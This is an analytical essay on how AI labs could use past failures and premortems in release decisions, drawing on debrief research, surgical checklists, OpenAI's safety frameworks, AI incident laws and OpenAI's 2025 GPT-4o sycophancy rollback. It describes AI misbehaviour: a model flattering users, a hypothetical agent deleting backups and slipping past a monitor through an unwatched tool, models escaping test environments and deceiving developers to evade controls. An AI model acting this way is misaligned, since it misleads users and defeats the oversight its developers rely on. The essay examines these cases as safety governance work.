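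Keiser and Arthur (2021) later combined 61 studies, with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found a larger effect of 0.79. But Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had included only performance, while Keiser and Arthur also counted knowledge, teamwork, and attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a summary for managers in child welfare. Greater confidence is a doubtful benefit for a release team. The two reviews probably also share many studies, so the second only partly confirms the first.

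Two reviews disagree about who should lead a debrief. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefs with a facilitator worked about three times as well as those without, but they had only two samples without one. Keiser and Arthur's later, larger review found that teams did better when they led their own debriefs, and this finding probably rests on more data. Keiser and Arthur also found that debriefs work better with an objective record, such as a video. AI labs have an advantage here because they can keep complete logs of what an agent did.

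These findings may not apply to release decisions. Of the 46 samples in the first review, 40 involved simulated tasks and only six came from real work. Those six did about as well as the rest, but the typical participant was someone like a medical trainee who practises reviving a newborn on a dummy, discusses the attempt and soon tries again. The trainee knows within minutes whether the attempt succeeded, and the next one is nearly the same task. A lab that debriefs after a launch may wait months for the next one, by which time the model is different and some of the team have moved on.

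Labs do repeat smaller tasks, though. They run the same kinds of test on successive models, attack their own safeguards, and hand models over from researchers to the rest of the staff. A short debrief after each of these tasks would be closer to what the studies tested than one large meeting after a launch.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded any session whose main purpose was to judge people. They argue that people share less and become defensive when they expect a review to have consequences for them. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson, who has asked executives how many failures in their organisations really deserve blame. They usually say 2% to 5%, but when she asks how many are treated as if they do, they say 70% to 90%.

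This is a problem for a lab that wants its postmortems to influence releases. If engineers know that the Safety Advisory Group will read their account before deciding whether to delay a launch, the account has consequences, and the favourable evidence on debriefs may not apply. The lab could hold the debrief first, among the people involved, and then give the advisory group a list of causes and fixes without names.

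### The surgical checklist

None of these studies covers what happens when a procedure becomes compulsory. Medicine has tested this on a very large scale with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. At set points, the surgical team stops to confirm the patient's identity and the operation, and to check that they have considered certain other steps. The checklist turns known mistakes into compulsory questions, much as a lab would if it made every release team answer questions drawn from past incidents. It isn't strictly a failure review, because nobody reads about a past case.

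Alex Haynes and colleagues tested the 19-item list in eight hospitals around the world and reported the results in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009). The share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks, and the World Health Organization estimated that the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

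From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital introduced its checklist with three months afterwards, covering 101 hospitals and more than 215,000 operations. Deaths within 30 days or before leaving hospital fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The complication rate changed little, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

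A result that is not statistically significant does not show that there was no effect. The researchers' range for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% decrease to a 3% increase, which rules out anything like the near-halving of 2009 but not a smaller, useful reduction. If the drop of 0.06 percentage points was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 patients who had surgery after the change.

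### Poor use, too little time or a weak tool

Critics first suspected that Ontario's surgeons weren't actually using the checklist. Hospitals reported their own compliance, and after the first few months the provincial figure never fell below 98%. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, didn't believe numbers that high. When a Dutch hospital made the checklist mandatory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. The surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped develop the checklist, suspected that a government order changes little without a serious effort to change how surgical teams work (The Incidental Economist, *When checklists work and when they don’t*). He added that without a measure of actual use, it was hard to know what the study had tested.

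This is plausible, and Urbach and colleagues accept that it might be the reason. The province didn't require formal team training, so what hospitals provided may have been limited. But 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had used a special intervention or educational programme to introduce the checklist, so nearly all did more than hand out a form.

The operations in which staff completed the list don't reliably show its effect either. In the Dutch hospital, patients whose teams completed it fully were much less likely to die. But teams probably skip a checklist most often when a patient is bleeding badly or has arrived in the middle of the night, and those patients are more likely to die anyway. A lab could easily make the same mistake by crediting thorough reviews for launches that go well, if teams skip those reviews when they are in trouble.

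Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change* lists Gawande's objections that the study included too few operations and too many simple cases, and allowed only three months between introducing the change and evaluating it. The period after the change ran from the start of the fourth month to the end of the sixth, which is longer than some critics implied but still short for changing habits.

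Urbach and colleagues had partial answers to all of this. Longer and shorter periods gave similar results, and hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that waited for the deadline. Including low-risk patients didn't hide a large benefit either. About 60% of the patients had gone home the same day, and few of them would have died with or without a checklist. But among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, a relative drop of about 8%, almost the same as for all patients.

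Third, the checklist may never have been as effective as it looked in 2009. Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick argued this in a 2019 debate with Haynes and Gawande, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* Good hospitals already required most of the steps on the list, and no single step had been enough to reduce deaths. The 2009 study had no comparison group, and its hospitals knew that researchers were watching. The only randomised trial, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant drop in deaths. It also excluded patients whose teams hadn't followed the list, which tends to make a treatment look more effective.

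Haynes and Gawande replied by citing two programmes that gave hospitals more help. Scotland required the checklist as part of a national safety campaign, and deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39%. A 2024 review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, gives the fall as 36.6%. Patients who didn't have surgery showed no such improvement, so general progress in Scottish hospitals doesn't explain the fall. In South Carolina, hospitals could volunteer for a programme with coaching and team training. Deaths fell by 22% in the hospitals that finished it, but not across the state as a whole.

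| Programme | How hospitals came to use the checklist | Deaths | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | Joined a study | 1.5% to 0.8% | Staff knew researchers were watching |
| Ontario | Had to report use; no required team training | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | Teams may not have really used it |
| Scotland | Had to use it, with support | 37% to 39% lower | Other parts of the safety campaign |
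| South Carolina | Volunteered, with coaching | 22% lower in hospitals that finished | Those hospitals were already more capable |

Scotland is the most informative of the four because hospitals there also had to use the checklist and their patients did better, which shows that compulsion alone isn't the problem. Before the programme, the death rate was falling by 0.003 percentage points a year. It fell by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing the checklist, then by 0.019 points a year afterwards. Perhaps hospitals made a one-off gain and kept it. Or perhaps the campaign caused most of the improvement, and progress slowed when people paid less attention to it.

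Most likely, the 2009 study overstated the checklist's effect, and Ontario's hospitals also got less out of it than they could have. Nobody can say how much each contributed to the difference in results, because nobody observed how teams in Ontario's operating rooms used the checklist. The two sides disagree less than their debate suggests. Urbach and Dimick still want hospitals to use checklists because they improve teamwork, and Haynes and Gawande concede that teams with the capacity to improve are most likely to use them well.

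A rule that every release team must review past incidents would probably have as little effect as Ontario's checklist requirement if teams only had to tick a box to show compliance. England's health service also required the checklist early and without much support, and hospitals recorded very high use, but meaningful use was patchy. A lab would need to ask for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the review, such as the incident the team found most relevant and the test it ran as a result.

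### Databases nobody opens and investigations that change little

NASA required project managers to use its Lessons Learned Information System, a searchable database of past problems. In 2012 the agency's Inspector General found that managers rarely consulted it or added to it. As in Ontario, there was a gap between the written procedure and daily practice. To use the database, an engineer with a deadline has to stop work, guess the right search terms and read records that mostly concern other people's hardware. An engineer who finds nothing useful is unlikely to try again.

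Writing good reports doesn't guarantee change either. In *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), Peerally and colleagues argued that hospitals investigating serious harm to patients look too hard for a single cause, that they often respond with weak measures such as more training, and that few check later whether the measures worked. Hospitals also tend to treat each case separately, so nobody notices when several wards have had the same problem. This argument draws on the literature, not an experiment, but it fits earlier fieldwork by Tucker and Edmondson, who watched nurses deal with everyday breakdowns and concluded that hospitals weren't learning from them.

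Weak measures are attractive because they don't cause delays. After an agent deletes a customer's files, a lab can remind its engineers to check permissions, or it can change the software so that agents can't access live data unless someone grants permission. The reminder takes five minutes but works only if everyone remembers it. The software change might delay a launch by a week, but it would protect customers even if everyone involved in the incident had left the company.

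### Few releases, changing models and rare harms

Researchers couldn't tell whether an apparent 8% fall in surgical deaths in Ontario was real, even with data on more than 100,000 operations over three months. An AI lab makes far too few releases to measure the effect of its own reviews this way. Even if a new review procedure halved the share of releases that lead to a serious incident, from 20% to 10%, the lab would need about 200 releases before the change and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Its models and tests would change long before then, and its review procedure probably would too.

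One advantage of small numbers is that a lab with ten releases a year could have an independent observer sit in on every review, whereas no health ministry can send one to every operation. The observer could see whether the team read the old incidents or skimmed them, and whether anyone changed a test afterwards. This information was missing in Ontario, and a lab could collect it cheaply.

A more serious obstacle is that models change. A debrief helps people because the next task resembles the last one, and a rocket company can inspect the same valve on the next flight. Learning that a certain phrase gets one model to ignore its rules may be useless for the next model, but learning that a test machine was connected to the internet because nobody had checked the settings is useful for any model that runs on that machine. Reviewers with limited time should probably look first for lessons about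 permissions, monitoring and who needed to be told, because these should last longer than lessons about how a particular model behaves.

Other organisations' failures are more valuable to learn from when harms are rare. Airlines improved after accidents at other airlines, and with so few crashes, they would have learned little from their own accidents alone. Learning this way requires the other airline's accident to become public in useful detail. A lab that hears only that a competitor had "a security incident" can't check whether it has the same weakness.

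The hardest condition to meet is investigating a near miss as thoroughly as a disaster. NASA investigated thoroughly after it lost Columbia, but not after the Atlantis flight in 2002, when the fault was already visible and flights were going ahead. A release team reviewing a near miss is in the same position as NASA in 2002, with a launch date and no casualties. A lab could decide in advance which kinds of event will stop a release until someone has explained them, even if they did no harm. An agent getting past a barrier that should have stopped it would be an obvious candidate.

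## What lab safety frameworks and laws require

When OpenAI's monitoring system finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary during training or testing, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work, even if the violation did no harm, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

That rule covers an event as it happens. A release team also needs to know about failures from months ago, often in other models. Whether it hears about them depends partly on whether the lab's own rules or the law require anyone to consider past incidents, and if so, who must do it, before which decision, and what record they must leave.

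### Past failures in OpenAI's two frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't require a review of past incidents before a release or mention premortems. Past failures inform its threat models, but otherwise they serve mainly as optional evidence. To show that users can't get around a model's refusals, staff could count the jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) that people found in earlier deployments. To show that a model won't act against human values, they could review user reports and monitoring records from earlier models. OpenAI gives these checks as examples and says they aren't a definitive checklist, so a Safeguards Report could omit them all.

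This matters more because OpenAI expects to reuse safeguards, and says most deployments may need few new ones. If a filter has protected three models, its past failures are some of the best evidence about whether it will protect a fourth. OpenAI does promise to review its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working as expected, but it doesn't have to look for that evidence before a launch.

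OpenAI also promises to document the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations. Someone could later use these records to check whether the group had considered a particular incident, but only if the group had written it down.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, mentions incidents by name. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, counting more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change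 or shut down a model.

Under the newer framework, OpenAI's risk assessments draw on tests, outside research, experts, experience with other deployed models and, "if applicable, investigations of serious incidents or critical safety incidents". "If applicable" could mean either that assessors must use any relevant investigation or that they may decide for themselves what is relevant. Either way, someone has to look at the old incidents to find out whether they apply, and OpenAI doesn't name anyone responsible for doing so.

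The framework is also vague about what happens between an incident and the next assessment. Response teams investigate and find the root cause. OpenAI then takes steps to fix that cause and "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record what it learned. The framework would allow a team to fix a faulty permission setting and skip the retrospective if it decided one wasn't needed. People assessing a new model months later would then have no account of the fault, and might not know to check whether the new system has the same one.

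The framework's coverage of near misses is even weaker. Its list includes serious incidents and critical safety incidents, legal categories that mostly involve actual harm. The assessors might learn of a harmless escape during training through what OpenAI calls its "internal research and signals", but the framework doesn't require that they be told about it.

OpenAI considers failures at other labs separately, when it assesses whether the framework itself is still adequate. It does this at least once a year, and one of the factors is "other incidents affecting the industry". This could improve the rules for every later release, but it wouldn't help a team launching next week, because up to a year could pass before OpenAI considers another lab's incident.

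A serious incident can also lead OpenAI to reassess the model involved. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI keeps a Model Report describing the risks it found and what it did about them. It updates the report if it has reason to think an incident has materially undermined the case for accepting those risks. The update concerns a model already released, and OpenAI assesses the next model separately.

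OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after the attack on Hugging Face and the early tests of Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the document dated back to 2023. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But the rewrite was unfinished on August 18, eleven days after the company determined that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

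So a failure helped change the rules, although OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to Hugging Face. The rewritten rules will be more useful for later releases if they also specify who must read about smaller failures.

### Reviews before staff use and before release

OpenAI's newer rules on moving a model from one stage to the next contain the clearest link between recorded failures and a release decision. OpenAI set out the rules in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes them in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

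During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think training alone can make its models safe yet. Once employees use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal systems. OpenAI calls this a big change in risk. Before allowing this use, staff test whether the model behaves as intended and how easily monitors can follow its actions. Some tests check for a specific failure, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave.

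| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for ordinary work | The model's training, automated filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | The model's training, automated filters and investigations afterwards |

OpenAI uses what it sees during internal deployment to help decide about public release. Its review of the alerts from that period answers most of the four questions better than either framework does, because someone looks at a definite set of records around a known decision.

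But the records concern the model about to be released. If an earlier model deleted an employee's files in March and the new one hasn't yet done anything similar, the new model's records will contain no alert for this kind of failure. Reviewers will miss the old failure unless someone has turned it into a test or remembers to bring it up.

The reviews also depend on what monitoring detects. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and hadn't covered all training or other use of models with tools. The company now monitors all internal use of its frontier models with tools, according to 日本時事新聞. That should produce a fuller record, but staff will also have many more alerts to check, most of them probably harmless.

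OpenAI says it will investigate every safeguard failure, even those that cause no harm. On paper, this meets the hardest condition from spaceflight and aviation, which is to investigate a near miss as if it had been a disaster. It is unclear how far each investigation goes and whether its findings have to reach the people reviewing the next model.

### A colleague who has to object

OpenAI has stricter plans for training runs than for releases. The stricter plans centre on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Safety-critical industries used such arguments before AI labs did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

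Besides good test results, a safety case needs an argument for why those results support its claim. For the claim that a coding agent won't destroy customers' data, the argument might be that the agent can't write to live data, that a monitor would stop it even if it could, and that staff could restore anything it deleted. A reviewer can then challenge each step.

In guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting scored on the results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of aviation safety cases would be hard because new abilities emerge at each level. The guidelines are partly a plan, since OpenAI was putting them into practice internally when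 they came out, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account on a Chinese financial news site.

The guidelines include something close to a premortem. After the training team writes its safety case, a colleague must write an objection report, looking for flaws in the argument and making a separate assessment of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run.

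The last step of Klein's procedure is weak because the project manager can ignore any item on the list of reasons the project might fail. OpenAI fixes this by requiring the training team to answer objections and letting a reviewer who finds an answer poor stop the work. The senior leader in charge of the run is also directly responsible for the safety case, and OpenAI reportedly counts this responsibility in performance reviews.

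Oddly, OpenAI gives its reviewers more power over training than over release. One reviewer who thinks a training run is unsafe can stop it, but the same person on the Safety Advisory Group would be unable to stop the resulting model's public release, because the group only makes recommendations.

There may be a good reason to treat training and releases differently. A paused run can resume later, and OpenAI considers unreleased models riskier in some ways because they haven't finished their safety training. But a veto over a release would be just as easy to lift, and releasing a model exposes many more people to it. If the objection report proves useful for training, OpenAI will have a reason to require one before launches too.

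The guidelines also say that if someone finds a problem that could invalidate an existing safety case, such as a security hole, OpenAI should start its plan for pausing every affected training run. A failure in one run could therefore stop another that relies on the same protection. Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks has such a direct rule for releases.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework also called for a safety case review before the company launched a model that had reached certain capability levels. It extended this to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has influenced OpenAI more directly, and OpenAI says its own Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy.

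### Assuming the safety case is false

Someone writing an objection report can look hard for holes and conclude that there aren't any, but reviewers in a premortem have to assume a failure and explain it. An organiser could add a premortem to a safety case by telling reviewers, "It is three months after launch. Every test result in this document was genuine, and the conclusion was still false. What happened?"

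The second sentence of that instruction requires reviewers to look for the gap between the evidence and the claim. Without it, they could simply say that somebody ran a test badly.

Here is how it might go for the invented coding agent that deleted a customer's backups:

| Claim in the safety case | How it proved false | What the team does about it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't write to live data | Testers used a copy of the system with stricter permissions than the real one | Repeat the test with the real settings |
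| A monitor stops any attempt to delete data | The monitor looks for delete commands, but the agent used a storage tool's "clean up" option | Add that tool to the monitor's tests |
| Staff can restore whatever the agent deletes | The agent deleted the backups | Keep a copy that the agent's account can't reach |

None of these answers shows the safety case is wrong, since people can invent a failure for any argument. But each suggests something the team can check before launch, and an agent that passes the new tests has a stronger safety case.

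The exercise may be most useful for finding causes that defeat several protections at once. OpenAI layers its safety measures so that if one fails, another can limit the damage, which works best if the layers fail independently. Suppose the estimates in a safety case are a 1% chance that the permissions fail and a 5% chance that the monitor misses a deletion. If these failures are independent, the chance of both happening is 0.05%, or one launch in 2,000.

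Then someone in the premortem points out that the permissions and the monitor read their settings from the same file. If that file is wrong in 0.5% of launches, and a wrong file disables both, the total risk is about 0.55%, eleven times the original figure, even if the separate tests of each layer were accurate. A reviewer who checks the claims one at a time can easily miss the shared file, but having to explain how everything failed together gives people a reason to look for it.

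The results of a premortem would fit naturally in the written justification that OpenAI's newer framework already requires. Before accepting a model's remaining risk, OpenAI records why that risk is acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A premortem would push a team to name specific conditions, such as "this holds only while the agent can't reach the backups", which somebody could monitor after launch. An ordinary discussion might instead produce something general about new attack techniques.

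Nobody seems to have tested this combination. The nearest evidence is the flu experiment by Veinott and colleagues, in which students who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than students who only critiqued it. This gives some reason to think that assuming failure adds something beyond criticism, but the students weren't examining a technical argument, and nobody checked whether they found the plan's real flaws.

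If a lab tries a premortem, reviewers should write their answers and estimate the risk before they see the training team's response. In the same flu experiment, people's confidence recovered once they had written down solutions. A confident response from the training team could similarly restore reviewers' confidence, whether or not the team had fixed anything.

### What the law requires after an incident

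The EU comes closest to requiring labs to learn from near misses. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. OpenAI wrote its newer framework partly to meet the code.

Companies that follow the code's safety and security chapter agree to consider serious incidents and near misses, involving their own models or similar ones, when they identify a model's risks. The code also suggests gathering evidence from past incident data and incident databases. Because a company has to assess these risks before it puts a model on the European market, the code ties past failures to a release decision.

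OpenAI's public account of its process is narrower. It mentions investigations of serious incidents "if applicable", but not near misses or incident databases. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of a fuller framework, so it may still consider them, but outsiders can't tell from the summary how it decides which near misses to consider.

Even under the code, companies need only take these events into account. A company could list six near misses, say that it had considered them, and launch the model unchanged. Sometimes that would be the right decision. But readers couldn't tell from the list whether the company had spent a week on careful work or ten minutes searching online. Similarly, a completed surgical checklist in Ontario could mean that the team had paused to go through the checks or had just ticked the boxes.

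The code's reporting rules are more exact. A company has two days to make a first report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. Each deadline starts when the company learns that its model may have been involved in the incident.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law counts four kinds of event:

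- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

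Most near misses are not on this list. If a model escapes from a test environment, reads some files on another company's server and hurts nobody, the developer probably has to report it only if the model used deception and the episode pointed to a much greater danger. Developers may still disclose such events voluntarily or have to report them under data breach laws.

The California law requires large developers to explain how they respond to critical incidents and how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. But the law treats these as separate subjects, and a developer can describe both without saying how an incident involving one model affects the decision about the next.

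From 2027, the state's emergency services office is due to publish a yearly summary of the incidents, anonymized and aggregated. This could show whether some kinds of failure are becoming more common. It would be much less useful to a release team, because a count of companies that lost control of a model doesn't tell engineers which monitor failed or which setting caused the failure.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

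### Reporting a failure and using it

A fast report can help customers protect themselves and let officials warn other companies. A lab that knows it must report a failure also has a reason to investigate it. But the reporting duty ends when the report arrives, and the lab's next release may be weeks away.

OpenAI's own disclosure procedure, as Fried and Sabin describe it, also doesn't specify who must read the account of a case before the next launch. Any employee can flag a suspected case. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. If managers decide against disclosure, an employee who disagrees can take the case to senior leadership.

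Suppose that on Monday a monitor fails to detect an agent copying files it shouldn't have. OpenAI publishes an account the following Tuesday. Two days later, the Safety Advisory Group recommends releasing a different model that relies on the same monitor. The security team has written an honest report and met its deadline, and the release team has completed every test on its list. Unless somebody connects the monitor's failure to the release, the new model launches with a monitor that failed ten days earlier.

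Complex incidents are likely to take longer, and OpenAI puts cases that involve other organisations on a slower track, so the public may wait longest to learn about the most important failures. Staff should hear sooner because, according to 卜, the September guidelines call for regular internal updates during an investigation. The guidelines also let employees apply to see the original records of what the model did. A release team could use that access if someone on the team knows about the investigation.

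One further rule would deal with much of this. Before a model moved to the next stage, its team would have to list every open investigation into a safeguard the model relies on. The model could not advance until someone had shown that each safeguard still worked or had replaced it. This would catch the failed monitor in the example, because the release team would have to look for open investigations before asking for approval. The rule would sometimes delay a launch over a fault that turned out to be trivial. It would also give engineers a reason to avoid opening an investigation close to a launch, so someone outside the release team would have to decide whether to open one.

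## OpenAI's review of the 2025 GPT-4o release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, even though a warning had reached the people deciding on the launch. The update made the model sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

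OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short one, came out on April 29. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training, the tests and the launch decision in much more detail. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had called the first account "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good outage postmortem.

In the first account, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term user feedback. It did not disclose until the second that some of its expert testers had felt uneasy before the launch. Another lab reading only the first account could have learned to be careful with user feedback, but would not have known that OpenAI had overridden a warning.

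### How several improvements added up to a fault

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o partly through reinforcement learning, using reward signals to score the model's answers. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

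An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user announces a bad business idea, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the honest answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.6. Users prefer flattery, so their approval scores are 0.4 for the honest answer and 0.95 for the flattering one. Suppose two engineers each make a change that moves 20% of the total weight from the main signal to user approval:

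| Changes made | Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Either one alone | 20% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Both | 40% | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Each engineer tests one change and finds that the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one. When the two changes are combined, training starts to reward flattery. OpenAI did test the combined model, but catching this problem also requires testing that model for flattery.

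### Good numbers and uneasy testers

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

None of the tests in the release process tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI was also developing tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to follow progress. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but the release process didn't yet include that work.

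OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good test results. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

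The favourable A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model trained on approval ratings will probably do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers have improved. The expert testers were the more independent check because they asked whether the model behaved as OpenAI wanted. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy.

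OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation) to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was fast, but with 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, the model could still give a lot of bad advice in a few days.

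### Was it a bad decision at the time?

OpenAI wrote its review knowing how the launch had turned out, so hindsight bias may have made the testers' remarks seem clearer than they were. "Slightly off" is a vague complaint. If testers make similar complaints about half of all updates, and nearly all of those updates turn out fine, such a complaint is weak evidence of a problem with any particular one. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers make such complaints. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it could have checked what testers had said about each.

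Still, the decision looks poor even without hindsight. ChatGPT already had a working model, so delaying the update would probably have done little harm. OpenAI could have spent a few days finding out what the testers had noticed before deciding whether to launch, for example by putting the same personal questions to the old and new versions and comparing the answers. OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so sycophancy was one of the more obvious things to check for.

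### Which remedies a premortem might have produced

OpenAI doesn't mention a premortem in either account, so any claim about what one would have achieved is conjecture. The table is based on a hypothetical premortem, held before launch, in which participants imagine that OpenAI has had to withdraw the update.

| What OpenAI promised | Would a premortem have produced it? (conjecture) |
|---|---|
| Change how training uses feedback, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction | Possibly, if the engineers who added the thumbs signal took part |
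| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Probably, because staff already knew about the risk |
| Treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, even when the numbers look good | Probably not, because this is a rule about whose evidence wins |
| Give expert testers' impressions more weight | Possibly, if the testers took part and had already tried the model |
| Let volunteers try some models in an early "alpha" phase | Possibly, as a suggested mitigation |
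| Improve the offline evaluations and A/B tests | In part, since someone might ask what the A/B test measured |
| Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | Perhaps, but going through the Model Spec line by line would be more reliable |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Unlikely, unless support or communications staff took part |

Of the remedies, sycophancy tests are the easiest to imagine coming out of a premortem, but they also needed one least. In Klein's stories, a premortem brings out something that one person knows and hasn't said, whereas people at OpenAI had already talked about the risk of sycophancy. OpenAI needed someone to turn that risk into a test before the launch, and Klein's procedure doesn't assign that job to anyone.

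A premortem could have helped make the testers' unease specific. The organiser might have asked, "We withdrew this update after four days. What had the testers noticed?" Someone could then have connected the testers' phrase "slightly off" with the earlier discussions of sycophancy, which would have suggested a test that staff could run in an afternoon.

The promise to let behaviour problems block a launch matters most, because it directly addresses the judgment that failed. Even if a premortem had put "the model flatters people" at the top of the list, the executive would still have had to weigh that worry against good test results, much as OpenAI did in April. Under the promised rule, OpenAI can block a launch on testers' impressions alone, even if users like the model. It still has to decide how serious those impressions must be, and it sets no threshold in its account.

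OpenAI expected the GPT-4o release to be "a fairly subtle update" and didn't announce it in advance. A lab that held premortems only before major launches would have skipped this one. OpenAI's framework for severe risks wouldn't have helped either, because it covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, and flattery falls far short of that. OpenAI later concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. A half-day premortem before every update would be hard to sustain, but a lab could ask staff to spend ten minutes writing privately about how the update might fail, then hold a longer session if several people named the same failure.

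### What happened to the promises

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model in August 2025, included an offline sycophancy test on which the main GPT-5 model did nearly three times better than the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training. This probably reduced sycophancy, but it gives the test a milder form of the A/B test's weakness, because a model trained on a score will tend to do well on similar scores. Publishing the result also doesn't show that OpenAI would have stopped the launch over a bad one.

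By September 2026, OpenAI's tests of behaviour covered much more than flattery. The system card for GPT-6 Astra introduced new alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, at respecting security boundaries and staying within what users had authorised.

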